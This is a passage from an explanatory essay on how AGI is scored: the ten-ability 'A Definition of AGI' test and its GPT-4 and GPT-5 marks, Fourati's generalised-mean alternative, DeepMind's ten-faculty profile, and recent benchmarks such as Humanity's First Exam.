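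The theory predates the argument about AGI, so nobody drew up its list of abilities to favour a particular AI model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly on this point, because a developer cannot pass by excelling at a convenient subset of the ten abilities. But it distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later choices Hendrycks and his co-authors made when they adapted the tests to machines and decided how much each should count.

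Some of those adaptations go well beyond CHC theory. Three points depend on making images and short videos, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. People can imagine the bear, but few could make the video without a camera or special software. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge this difference and use the output as a measurable stand-in for imagination. It is reasonable to want this ability in an AI, but hard to justify including it in a test of whether an AI matches a well-educated adult. A separate problem is whether even the ordinary tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people.

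### The ten abilities

The table shows how *A Definition of AGI* divides the 10 points for each ability, with one example of a task.

| Ability | How the 10 points are split | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Name the "Big Five" personality traits |
| Reading and writing | letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Find the typos in a document of several pages |
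| Mathematics | arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Work out the chance that a small plane is overbooked |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights |
| Working memory | text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | Watch a feature film and answer basic questions about it |
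| Long-term memory storage | associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | Repeat a phone number after two days of other activity |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | Find a path to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | phonetic coding 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | Say whether the nonsense words "snud" and "snit" rhyme |
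| Speed | ten skills, 1 each | Close a set of browser tabs one by one with a virtual mouse |

The knowledge and mathematics tasks resemble school and university exams. In the airline problem, a plane has 10 seats and 12 reservations. Seven passengers will definitely turn up, and each of the other five has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The plane is overbooked if at least four of those five arrive, which happens in 6 of the 32 equally likely combinations, so the probability of overbooking is 18.75%.

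On-the-spot reasoning corresponds to fluid intelligence. Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must follow from the premises, and induction is finding a rule from examples. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one task, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The system has been told that the crisps are mouldy, but it has to recognise that Mary probably doesn't know this.

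Three of the ten abilities involve memory. Working memory holds information while someone is using it, for example while reversing a list of numbers. Long-term storage is the ability to learn something and keep it. Its associative part covers links, such as matching a name to a face, its meaningful part covers the gist of a story or conversation, and its verbatim part covers exact wording or layout. Retrieval is the ability to find what is already in memory, quickly and without making things up. A language model *hallucinates* when it makes something up and presents it as fact.

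The speed tests cover searching, comparing items side by side, reading, writing, arithmetic, four kinds of quick reaction or judgement, and pointing with a mouse. The standard for each is the average speed of a well-educated adult. Any time the system spends "thinking" about a simple task counts against it.

In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, so a psychologist might give it more weight than hearing. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave every ability 10 points because the same correlation may not hold in AI systems. They explain few of the divisions within each ability, but they do say that visual working memory gets extra weight, at 4 points, because other parts of the test already cover some memory for text and sound. CHC theory does not require speech recognition to count four times as much as rhythm. The paper accepts that other weights could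 be reasonable. Whether the ten marks should be added together at all is a separate question.

The rules for partial credit also affect the total. In algebra, a system earns one point for problems at the level of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and another for competition problems. Perception has five tasks, including captioning an image and spotting a physically impossible event in a video. A system earns 2 points if it is proficient at one of them and 4 if it is proficient at all five, so being proficient at four earns the same score as being proficient at one. Visual reasoning has no partial credit. A system earns 2 points if it exceeds 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover spatial puzzles, folding and rotating shapes, charts, physical actions and clock faces, and 0 otherwise.

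### From a task to a mark

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and gives examples of them, but does not supply a dataset that can be run and marked automatically. Anyone may test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score more durable than an ordinary benchmark, since a grader in 2030 could replace a test that had become too easy or that developers had trained their models on. It also means that two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

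The appendices name datasets and pass marks for many tasks, and a pass is usually necessary but not sufficient. For planning, a system needs at least 90% on each of two benchmarks, but a grader could still withhold the point if the system failed at similar plans. For arithmetic, however, scoring more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is enough for both points as long as the grader checks for memorisation.

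Changing a question slightly can show whether a system has memorised it. In a GSM8K problem, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow pens, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red pens, which makes 98 pens in all. If she buys seven bags of blue pens instead, the answer is 107. A system that still answers 98 has probably memorised the original.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also does not specify whether a system must show an ability unaided or may do so after a tester has prompted it. Two graders could therefore watch the same system fail at first, succeed after a more careful prompt, and give it different marks.

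Induction has the most exact scoring rule of all the reasoning tasks. It uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of patterns has one piece missing and the test-taker has to find the rule that determines it. Hendrycks and his co-authors have two private sets of these puzzles, and each set exists both as pictures and as descriptions in words. The grading goes as follows:

1. The tester gives the system both sets in words and finds its percentile on each, compared with a human population.
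2. The tester averages the two percentiles.
3. An average below the 50th percentile earns nothing, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns 1 point, and one at the 90th or above earns 2.
4. The tester repeats the process with the pictures, for up to 2 more points.

A system at the 96th percentile on one verbal set and the 82nd on the other averages 89 and earns 1 point. If it reached the 84th percentile on the weaker set, it would average 90 and earn 2. Keeping the puzzles private stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from reproducing the published marks exactly. Outsiders would need a different set, with its own human percentiles.

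GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that the top models did worse than most people on Raven's puzzles shown as pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when the same puzzles were described in words. GPT-5 therefore probably got full marks for the words and none for the pictures. An engineer found that models did much worse on related puzzles when the grid was larger but the logic was the same, a change people would hardly notice. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main difficulty was seeing the puzzles, not reasoning about them.

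To grade hallucination, a tester turns off internet search and other outside tools, because the task tests what the model itself can retrieve. The example questions include traps, such as a request to describe the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign. A good answer would point out that Napoleon never fought there. To earn all 4 points, the system must also hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of very specific factual questions.

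GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions, according to Khoja and Hiscott, and scored 0 out of 4. It would have scored the same at 6%. A system could in principle meet the limit by declining to answer nearly everything, but it would lose points for general knowledge. A model therefore scores best overall if it knows a lot and recognises when it is unsure.

The tests of long-term memory storage take the most time. The tester gives the system some information, followed by 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then checks what it remembers. The check must take place in a new session so that the system cannot look back at the earlier conversation. Depending on the test, the system must remember the plot of a 3,000-word story, use an invented cipher when given the cipher's name, or keep using the Oxford comma for a user who asked for it a week before.

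*A Definition of AGI* sets a numerical standard for recalling lists of 10 to 20 words. The system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be on the list. A system that recalls 18 words from a list of 20 and adds two wrong ones passes, because 18 out of 20 is 90% on both measures. If it adds a third wrong word, it fails, because only 18 of its 21 words, or about 86%, are on the list. Many educated adults would probably fail to meet this standard without rehearsing the list.

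### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

*A Definition of AGI* reported these results in 2025, with GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode. The last column is the maximum mark of 10 minus GPT-5's mark.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
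| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 gets 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning: 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 0 for adaptation. Its total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Some articles give 58%, the figure in the first version of the paper. The one-point difference is too small to matter because the score depends on hand grading.

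GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and his co-authors graded could not take in or produce pictures or sound, so it could not earn these points. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. The remaining five came from general knowledge and from reading and writing, where GPT-4 had trouble with long documents, careful proofreading and even the spelling of single words. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often several letters long, so they find it hard to count the *r*'s in "raspberry".

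A zero in the table can have different causes. GPT-4 scored zero for vision because it could not process images at all. It scored zero for reasoning because it missed the lowest pass mark on all five tasks, although it could solve some logic problems. GPT-5 came closer to passing in visual reasoning, the part of visual processing where it scored zero (it scored 4 points for visual processing overall). Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, the benchmark of spatial puzzles, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. People average 88.9%, and the pass mark for the full benchmark is 80%.

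Long-term memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities on which both models scored zero, and the reason is how developers build them. Training sets a model's internal values, called *weights*, which don't change with use after the model's release. During a conversation, the model can also use its *context window*, the text and other material it can take into account at once, but this window is empty at the start of each new session. Every storage test requires a new session, so a model with fixed weights and no outside help will fail them all, however large it is or however intelligent in other ways.

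Developers work around this with methods such as very long context windows and searchable stores of documents. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these "capability contortions" and think they hide the missing ability, though whether they should count is debatable. They also think long context windows are too expensive and unreliable for work that builds up over days or weeks.

GPT-5's other losses were more scattered. It read, wrote and did arithmetic at least as fast as people, which earned it 3 of the 10 points for speed, but it was slow with images, sound and the mouse. Khoja and Hiscott add that it sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks. In working memory it got full marks for text, none for sound, 1 out of 4 for images and video, and 1 out of 2 for combinations. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory with a pass mark of 90%, it scored 59.7%, which is below the human average.

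The 43 missing points are easier to understand when sorted by cause than by ability. About 18 depended on images, video or sound. Another ten were for long-term storage, seven for speed, four for hallucination, two for fluency, and one each for culture and adaptation. Almost none of the shortfall was in the academic skills that most benchmarks tested.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a full AGI Score for a model released after GPT-5. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Khoja reposted the article he wrote with Hiscott, he said the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast of when an AI would score 95%, but he gave no new total. The work involved may be part of the reason, since a grader has to watch films with the system, judge whether its voice sounds natural and test days later what it remembers.

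Later results on other tests show which of GPT-5's missing points newer models may have earned. These results cannot be added up into a new AGI Score, because few come from the tests Hendrycks and his co-authors specified.

The clearest progress is in reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to make memorisation useless, and *A Definition of AGI* lists the ARC-AGI challenge as related to its induction test. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.1 solved 17.6% of the puzzles and that its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2% in December 2025. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 84.6% in early 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Given such a large improvement, a newer model would probably get more than GPT-5's 2 points for induction, but this isn't certain because the missing points require a high human percentile on Raven's puzzles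 in picture form.

The adaptation point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A system must make fewer than 15 errors in total to earn the point. ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in an unfamiliar game, similarly requires it to give up a rule that has stopped working.

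In spring 2026 the leading models were still bad at this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed the first level after working out that movements were mirrored. On the second level it discovered, at step 227, that it could also move the axis of the mirror. But it then began following nonexistent rules about punching holes and flipping things, and ended with a score of 0.15%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, concluded that an early success can hide a misunderstanding that the model then carries into the next level. Newer models overcame this weakness, at least on this benchmark, which they solved later in the year. A current model would probably earn the adaptation point, which requires passing an easier test than ARC-AGI-3.

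Visual reasoning improved more unevenly. Stanford researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, said of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can’t reliably tell time". Claw Times, a secondary source, gives the report's figure for reading an analogue clock as 50.1%. If that is right, the model was about 30 percentage points short of the pass mark for clock reading and would have earned neither of the two points for visual reasoning, whatever it scored on the other four benchmarks. The figure describes models from before the summer of 2026, so it is weak evidence about those released in the autumn.

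Perception has a similar obstacle. To earn the full 4 points, a system must score above 85% on IntPhys 2, a Meta benchmark of videos showing possible and impossible events. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance. They expected ordinary research to bring significant improvement, though they noted that some researchers, including LeCun, thought a more fundamental advance might be necessary.

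Hallucination rates already differed widely between companies in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott found that Anthropic's Claude models made things up far less often than OpenAI's and were approaching human rates. A Claude model might therefore have come much closer to the 4 points than GPT-5, which scored zero partly because of OpenAI's choices. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a larger test, AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health and law. VentureBeat reported that the models with the most correct answers were not always the most trustworthy. Greater knowledge alone may therefore not earn these points, because a model also has to hold back when it doesn't know the answer.

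There is less reason to expect progress on long-term storage. Khoja and Hiscott thought it was the only one of GPT-5's gaps that would need a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, while ordinary research and engineering could close the rest. One idea, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned in August 2025, is to update a model's weights while it is in use. In spring 2026, Todd still listed learning over more than about a week as a weakness. A model with that limitation might pass some of the 48-hour tests if its developers had given it a durable memory, but it would probably fail those that last a week.

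Sound and speed are easier problems. Khoja and Hiscott suspected that the large companies had given audio a low priority, since a start-up called Sesame AI had already built voice models that far outperformed theirs. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech, even with background noise, but lost points on the sounds within words, rhythm, music and the flow of conversation. Long pauses disrupt that flow, so a faster model could gain points for both voice and speed. But reasoning models often get better answers by taking longer, and the time they spend thinking counts against them when a grader asks them to say "hello" immediately.

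## Should the result be one number or a profile?

*A Definition of AGI* warns that its AGI Score can be misleading. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90%. It might pass a law exam, but by its next session it would have forgotten the client, the case and every correction to its work. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit the system despite its high score. They offer the total for convenience and recommend publishing it with the *cognitive profile*, the separate result for each ability.

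The total can mislead because it is a sum, so a mark gained for mathematics makes up for a mark lost for memory. *Compensability* is the extent to which a scoring rule allows this. The AGI Score is closer to a decathlon, where a great sprinter can make up for a poor javelin throw, than to a driving test, where a driver who goes through a red light fails even with perfect parking.

A system that scores 100% has full marks for everything, so it has no weaknesses for its strengths to compensate for. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects how far other systems appear to be from AGI, but not which systems count as AGI under the well-educated-adult definition.

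### Making weaknesses count for more

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system needs adequate competence in every essential ability, and that a plain average hides where it falls short. One of his arguments, from psychology, is that people's mental abilities depend on one another, so a weak working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning. Another, from engineering, is that the weakest component often limits a complex system. *A Definition of AGI* similarly compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, but its score still adds up the separate abilities.

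Fourati replaces the average with a *generalised mean*, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

M_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The table compares a balanced system that scores 50% on each of two abilities with an uneven one that scores 90% and 10%.

| Exponent | Kind of mean | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
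|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | arithmetic: add the scores and divide by *n* | 50% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 | geometric: multiply the scores and take the *n*th root | 50% | 30% |
| *p* = −1 | harmonic: average the reciprocals and invert the result | 50% | 18% |
| *p* → −∞ | the lowest score | 50% | 10% |

The formula is undefined at *p* = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but its value approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0.

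Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too generous. The lowest score alone is too crude because it ignores improvements in every ability but the weakest. He therefore calculates the mean for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, plots the results as a curve and divides the area under it by 2 to get its average height. The curve is flat for a balanced system and falls steeply as *p* decreases for an uneven one.

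He applied this to the first published version of the AGI Scores, in which GPT-5 had 58% and not 57%:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Using the area instead of the ordinary average lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Both models look further from AGI, but GPT-5's relative lead grows, from about twice GPT-4's score to more than three times.

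As a check, Fourati compares the results with scores on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, the set of abstract visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a broad set of reasoning problems. This is weak support, because the percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard the test designers chose to make them. The match on ARC-AGI-2 was also unlikely to last, because the best models solved most of those puzzles within months, while under Fourati's settings a system with no marks for storage cannot score above about 38%, even with full marks for everything else.

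His measure also gives 38% to the amnesiac system with the 90% AGI Score, and it would give the same result to a system that scored 38% on every ability. It is far from obvious that the two are equally general, since the first could do any task that fits into one session and the second would do most tasks badly.

### How much depends on the zero

Any list of numbers that includes a zero has a geometric mean of zero, and calculating its harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. This substitution matters for GPT-5, which scored zero on long-term storage.

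Its published profile, written as fractions, is 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The nine nonzero scores multiply to about 0.00726. Replacing the zero with 0.000001 and taking the tenth root of the full product gives 0.15, or 15%. If the substitute is 0.01 instead, the result is 39%. The table shows how the three measures change with these substitutes and with real marks for storage.

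| Value used for storage | Equivalent marks out of 10 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Area measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 60% | 54% | 54% |

The first two rows describe the same model with the same marks and differ only in the arbitrary substitute. A substitute of 0.01 is arguably more realistic, because a grader who awards whole marks out of 10 could not detect a millionth of an ability. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati writes his formula for scores from 0 to 100, where a floor of 0.000001 would make GPT-5's geometric mean about 10%. His published figure of 16% requires the scores to be fractions.

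Fourati's measure is meant to give some reward for fixing the worst weakness, but the lower rows show that it also gives a single hand-graded mark too much influence. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storage, and reports that its score on his measure rises substantially. On the 57% profile, the score rises from 23% to 54%, and the first of the three extra marks accounts for 25 of those 31 points. A model that learned only to remember a shopping list for two days might double its score.

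The result also depends on whether the scorer uses the geometric mean only between abilities or also within each one. When Fourati did both, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning dropped from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all five parts count equally, because it failed the card-sorting test of adaptation. Its score for speed dropped from 30% to almost nothing. Fourati takes this as evidence that even the 24% is too high, but it is better evidence that dividing an ability into more parts produces more zeros and a lower total, regardless of what the model can do.

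The method works much better when there are no zeros. Fourati also applied it to 17 benchmark results that Google had published for four models. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's own model, scored 67% on the area measure, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. GPT-5.1 is ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arithmetic mean, 58% to 57%, but behind it by geometric mean, 40% to 42%. The order changes because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and the Claude model 36.2%. That difference would matter to someone who wanted an assistant to operate office software, but the two original scores show it more clearly than either average.

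A more basic limitation of the engineering argument is that the weakness that limits a system depends on the job. A system that can't store memories is useless for a month-long project but can still translate a contract, and one that can't process sound can do both. No single exponent can represent all these cases. Fourati himself concludes that no one number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the ordinary average together with the stricter measures.

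### Weights, and what 57% means

The AGI Score also depends on how much each ability counts. Fourati questions some of the finer choices, such as the low weight for planning and adaptation, but moderate changes to the weights have a fairly small effect. If one of the ten abilities counted double, GPT-5 would score between 52% (with double weight on storage) and 61% (with double weight on either mathematics or reading and writing). GPT-4 would score between 25% and 32%, so GPT-5 would remain well ahead.

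The division into abilities has a similar effect, because it implicitly sets the weights. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory (working memory, storage and retrieval), and GPT-5 earned 8 of their 30 points. If memory counted as one ability, with the same weight as each of the other seven, GPT-5's average would rise from 57% to 65%. Psychologists separate the three in people because of how human scores vary, which doesn't establish that memory should make up 30% of a machine's score.

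Even with perfect weights, a score of 57% would not mean that GPT-5 had covered 57% of the distance to AGI, because equal gains in the score need not take equal amounts of time or effort. One point may require better audio software, and another a method of learning that nobody has invented. A typical graduate would also score below 100%, so GPT-5 was fewer than 43 points behind such a person overall, though much further behind in storage.

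Fourati goes further and argues that a system with a serious gap in any essential ability has only developed unevenly, rather than achieved a given fraction of AGI. That is the right way to read the 57%, which is a score on a particular exam and is useful for comparing two models that the same graders have tested.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In their March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the problem of adding abilities together by dividing cognition into ten faculties and giving a system a separate result for each. The first eight are basic building blocks. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalents in the AGI Score, with their points out of 100 where these are informative.

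| Faculty | What it covers | Nearest part of the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sound and text | visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions | writing, voice, use of a mouse |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | no separate marks |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills | part of long-term storage |
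| Memory | keeping track of facts, events and skills over time | general knowledge, storage, retrieval |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | deduction, induction |
| Metacognition | knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | avoiding hallucinations (4), indirectly |
| Executive functions | planning, self-control, switching between tasks | planning (1), adaptation (1), working memory (10) |
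| Problem solving | finding solutions in a particular domain | mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning |
| Social cognition | interpreting social cues and responding well | theory of mind (2), recognising facial expressions |

The DeepMind list covers self-knowledge and dealing with other people more fully. Metacognition includes *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Social cognition includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, none of which the AGI Score tests directly. The memory faculty also includes remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, and discarding outdated information.

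Speed is one of the AGI Score's ten abilities but not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would measure it across all the tasks and report it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without speed, GPT-5's AGI Score would be 54 points out of 90, or 60%. The AGI Score also includes three points for generating images directly. Burnell and colleagues treat this as something machines can do and people cannot, and leave it to later versions of their framework.

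Combining knowledge and retention in one memory faculty works less well. A model that knows more history, medicine and law than anyone alive, but forgets each conversation, could score above most people on memory as a whole. That score would hide the amnesia that *A Definition of AGI* warned about, just as a single overall score can. Tests of the separate learning faculty might reveal it, but only if they return to the material later. Burnell and colleagues do say that a robust system should retain what it learns.

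### How the profile would work

Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. If it does better than 620 out of 1,000 adults on attention, it scores at the 62nd percentile for that faculty.

The framework sets requirements for the tasks themselves:

- Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, so that a failure has a clear cause.
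- The questions should be *held out*, meaning that developers can't see them or train on them.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- Difficulty should range from tasks that almost everyone can do to tasks at the limit of human ability.
- Each faculty needs questions in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

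A percentile has a clearer meaning than a mark out of 10 because it compares the system with actual people. Its units are still uneven, since moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th usually takes a smaller improvement than moving from the 89th to the 99th. Once a system has beaten everyone in the sample, its percentile cannot rise further.

The framework still involves averaging, because testers must combine the results of many tasks to give each person and system a single score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that the simplest way is to pool the task scores, but that *item response theory* could give more reliable results. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. With either method, strong results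 on some tasks can still offset weak results on others within the same faculty.

Burnell and colleagues want every result to come with a measure of its uncertainty, which has three main sources. The tasks may be poorly written or too similar to one another, and they may measure something other than the intended faculty. The system may also give different answers when asked the same question again, especially in tasks with many steps. A report might, for example, put a system's reasoning between the 55th and 70th percentiles, and a rival at the 66th would not clearly be better. The published AGI Scores have no such ranges, although hand grading makes them uncertain too.

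### Tests published since March 2026

Burnell and colleagues published the framework with example profiles of hypothetical systems but no results for real ones. They judged existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are fully public. When they announced the framework, they named the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties.

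One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE tests models on questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, checking how accurately they judge their own confidence and then whether they decline to answer when they are unsure. The last check is useful because a model can correctly report that it is uncertain and still answer. The winners tested eight models from four families.

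DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. The name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions, but the new questions are elementary. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the 544 questions come in 136 families of four closely related items, and that DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private.

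The main score counts a family only if the model gets all four versions right across repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.6% on this stricter measure. Much of that drop is expected, because a model that has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, with independent errors, would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position in a picture.

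Under this scoring rule, three right answers in a family do not make up for a wrong one. The rule needs no substitute for zero, because it counts successes instead of multiplying scores. Across families it takes an ordinary average, so a model can still make up for poor counting with good work elsewhere. Within its narrow range, Humanity's First Exam penalises weaknesses more convincingly than a geometric mean does.

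Private questions create a problem of trust, because outsiders cannot inspect them and the company that sets them may also be testing its own model on them. DeepMind has begun to address this with a trial of testing inside cryptographically secure environments, announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

These tests don't yet provide a profile. Humanity's First Exam covers its own set of 20 basic capabilities, not the ten faculties, and a percentile requires human results, which neither Eros Innovation nor Rojas reports. For now, the tests can show which models do better at these tasks, but not how any model compares with a representative sample of adults.

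### How strict is "above the median in all ten"?

Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median in one or more of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything.

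Few people would meet the middle standard, although it sounds like a description of an ordinary, capable person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about 0.1% of people would meet it.

The correlations between people's abilities make the standard easier to meet. Suppose that scores in the ten faculties follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The share of people above the median in all ten is then exactly 1 in 11, or about 9%, for the following reason:

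1. Scores with this correlation behave as if each were the sum of two equally variable parts, a general part *G* that is the same for all ten faculties and a specific part *S* that differs from one faculty to the next.
2. A person is above the median in a faculty if *G* + *S* is greater than 0, which is the same as *S* being greater than −*G*.
3. The person is therefore above the median in all ten if −*G* is smaller than all ten values of *S*.
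4. These eleven numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that it is −*G* is 1 in 11.

With a correlation of 0.3 between faculties, the share above the median in every faculty would be about 4%. If the correlation were perfect, the share would be 50%, since anyone above the median in one faculty would be above it in all of them.

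At a correlation of 0.5, ten in eleven people fall below the median in at least one faculty and would count as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". That label is too harsh for a person or a machine at the 45th percentile in attention. The highest standard, the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, is even more extreme. If the faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of meeting it would be 1 in 10²⁰, and even with realistic correlations very few people could.

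The size of a shortfall matters more than whether there is one. A system at the 45th percentile in one faculty is like most people, who also fall below the median in something, while a system at the 1st percentile has a gap that could make it unfit for whole categories of work. Requiring a low minimum in every faculty, such as the 5th percentile, would separate these two systems better than requiring the median. Even if the ten faculties were unrelated, about 60% of people (0.95¹⁰) would be above that minimum in all of them. A model that forgot everything between sessions would fail, provided that the testers scored what it retains separately from what it already knew.

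## Do tests made for people measure the same abilities in machines?

A cognitive profile depends on the quality of its tests, and many of the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* come from tests that psychologists designed for people. In one task, the system takes the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 to the end and reverses the result. Psychologists use a similar test in which people repeat digits backwards. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who can reverse a long string usually also reasons better than average. A one-line computer program can reverse a million digits without an error even though it cannot reason.

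GPT-4 had a milder form of the same split. It got full marks for working memory in text, which includes reversing lists, and none of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its users say it measures. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a strict version, in which the ability must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Showing this can take a long time even when the test-takers are people. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that working memory was more than short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct.

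Sühr and his co-authors want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and design new tests for it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. One of the co-authors, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

### Whether a score means the same thing in two groups

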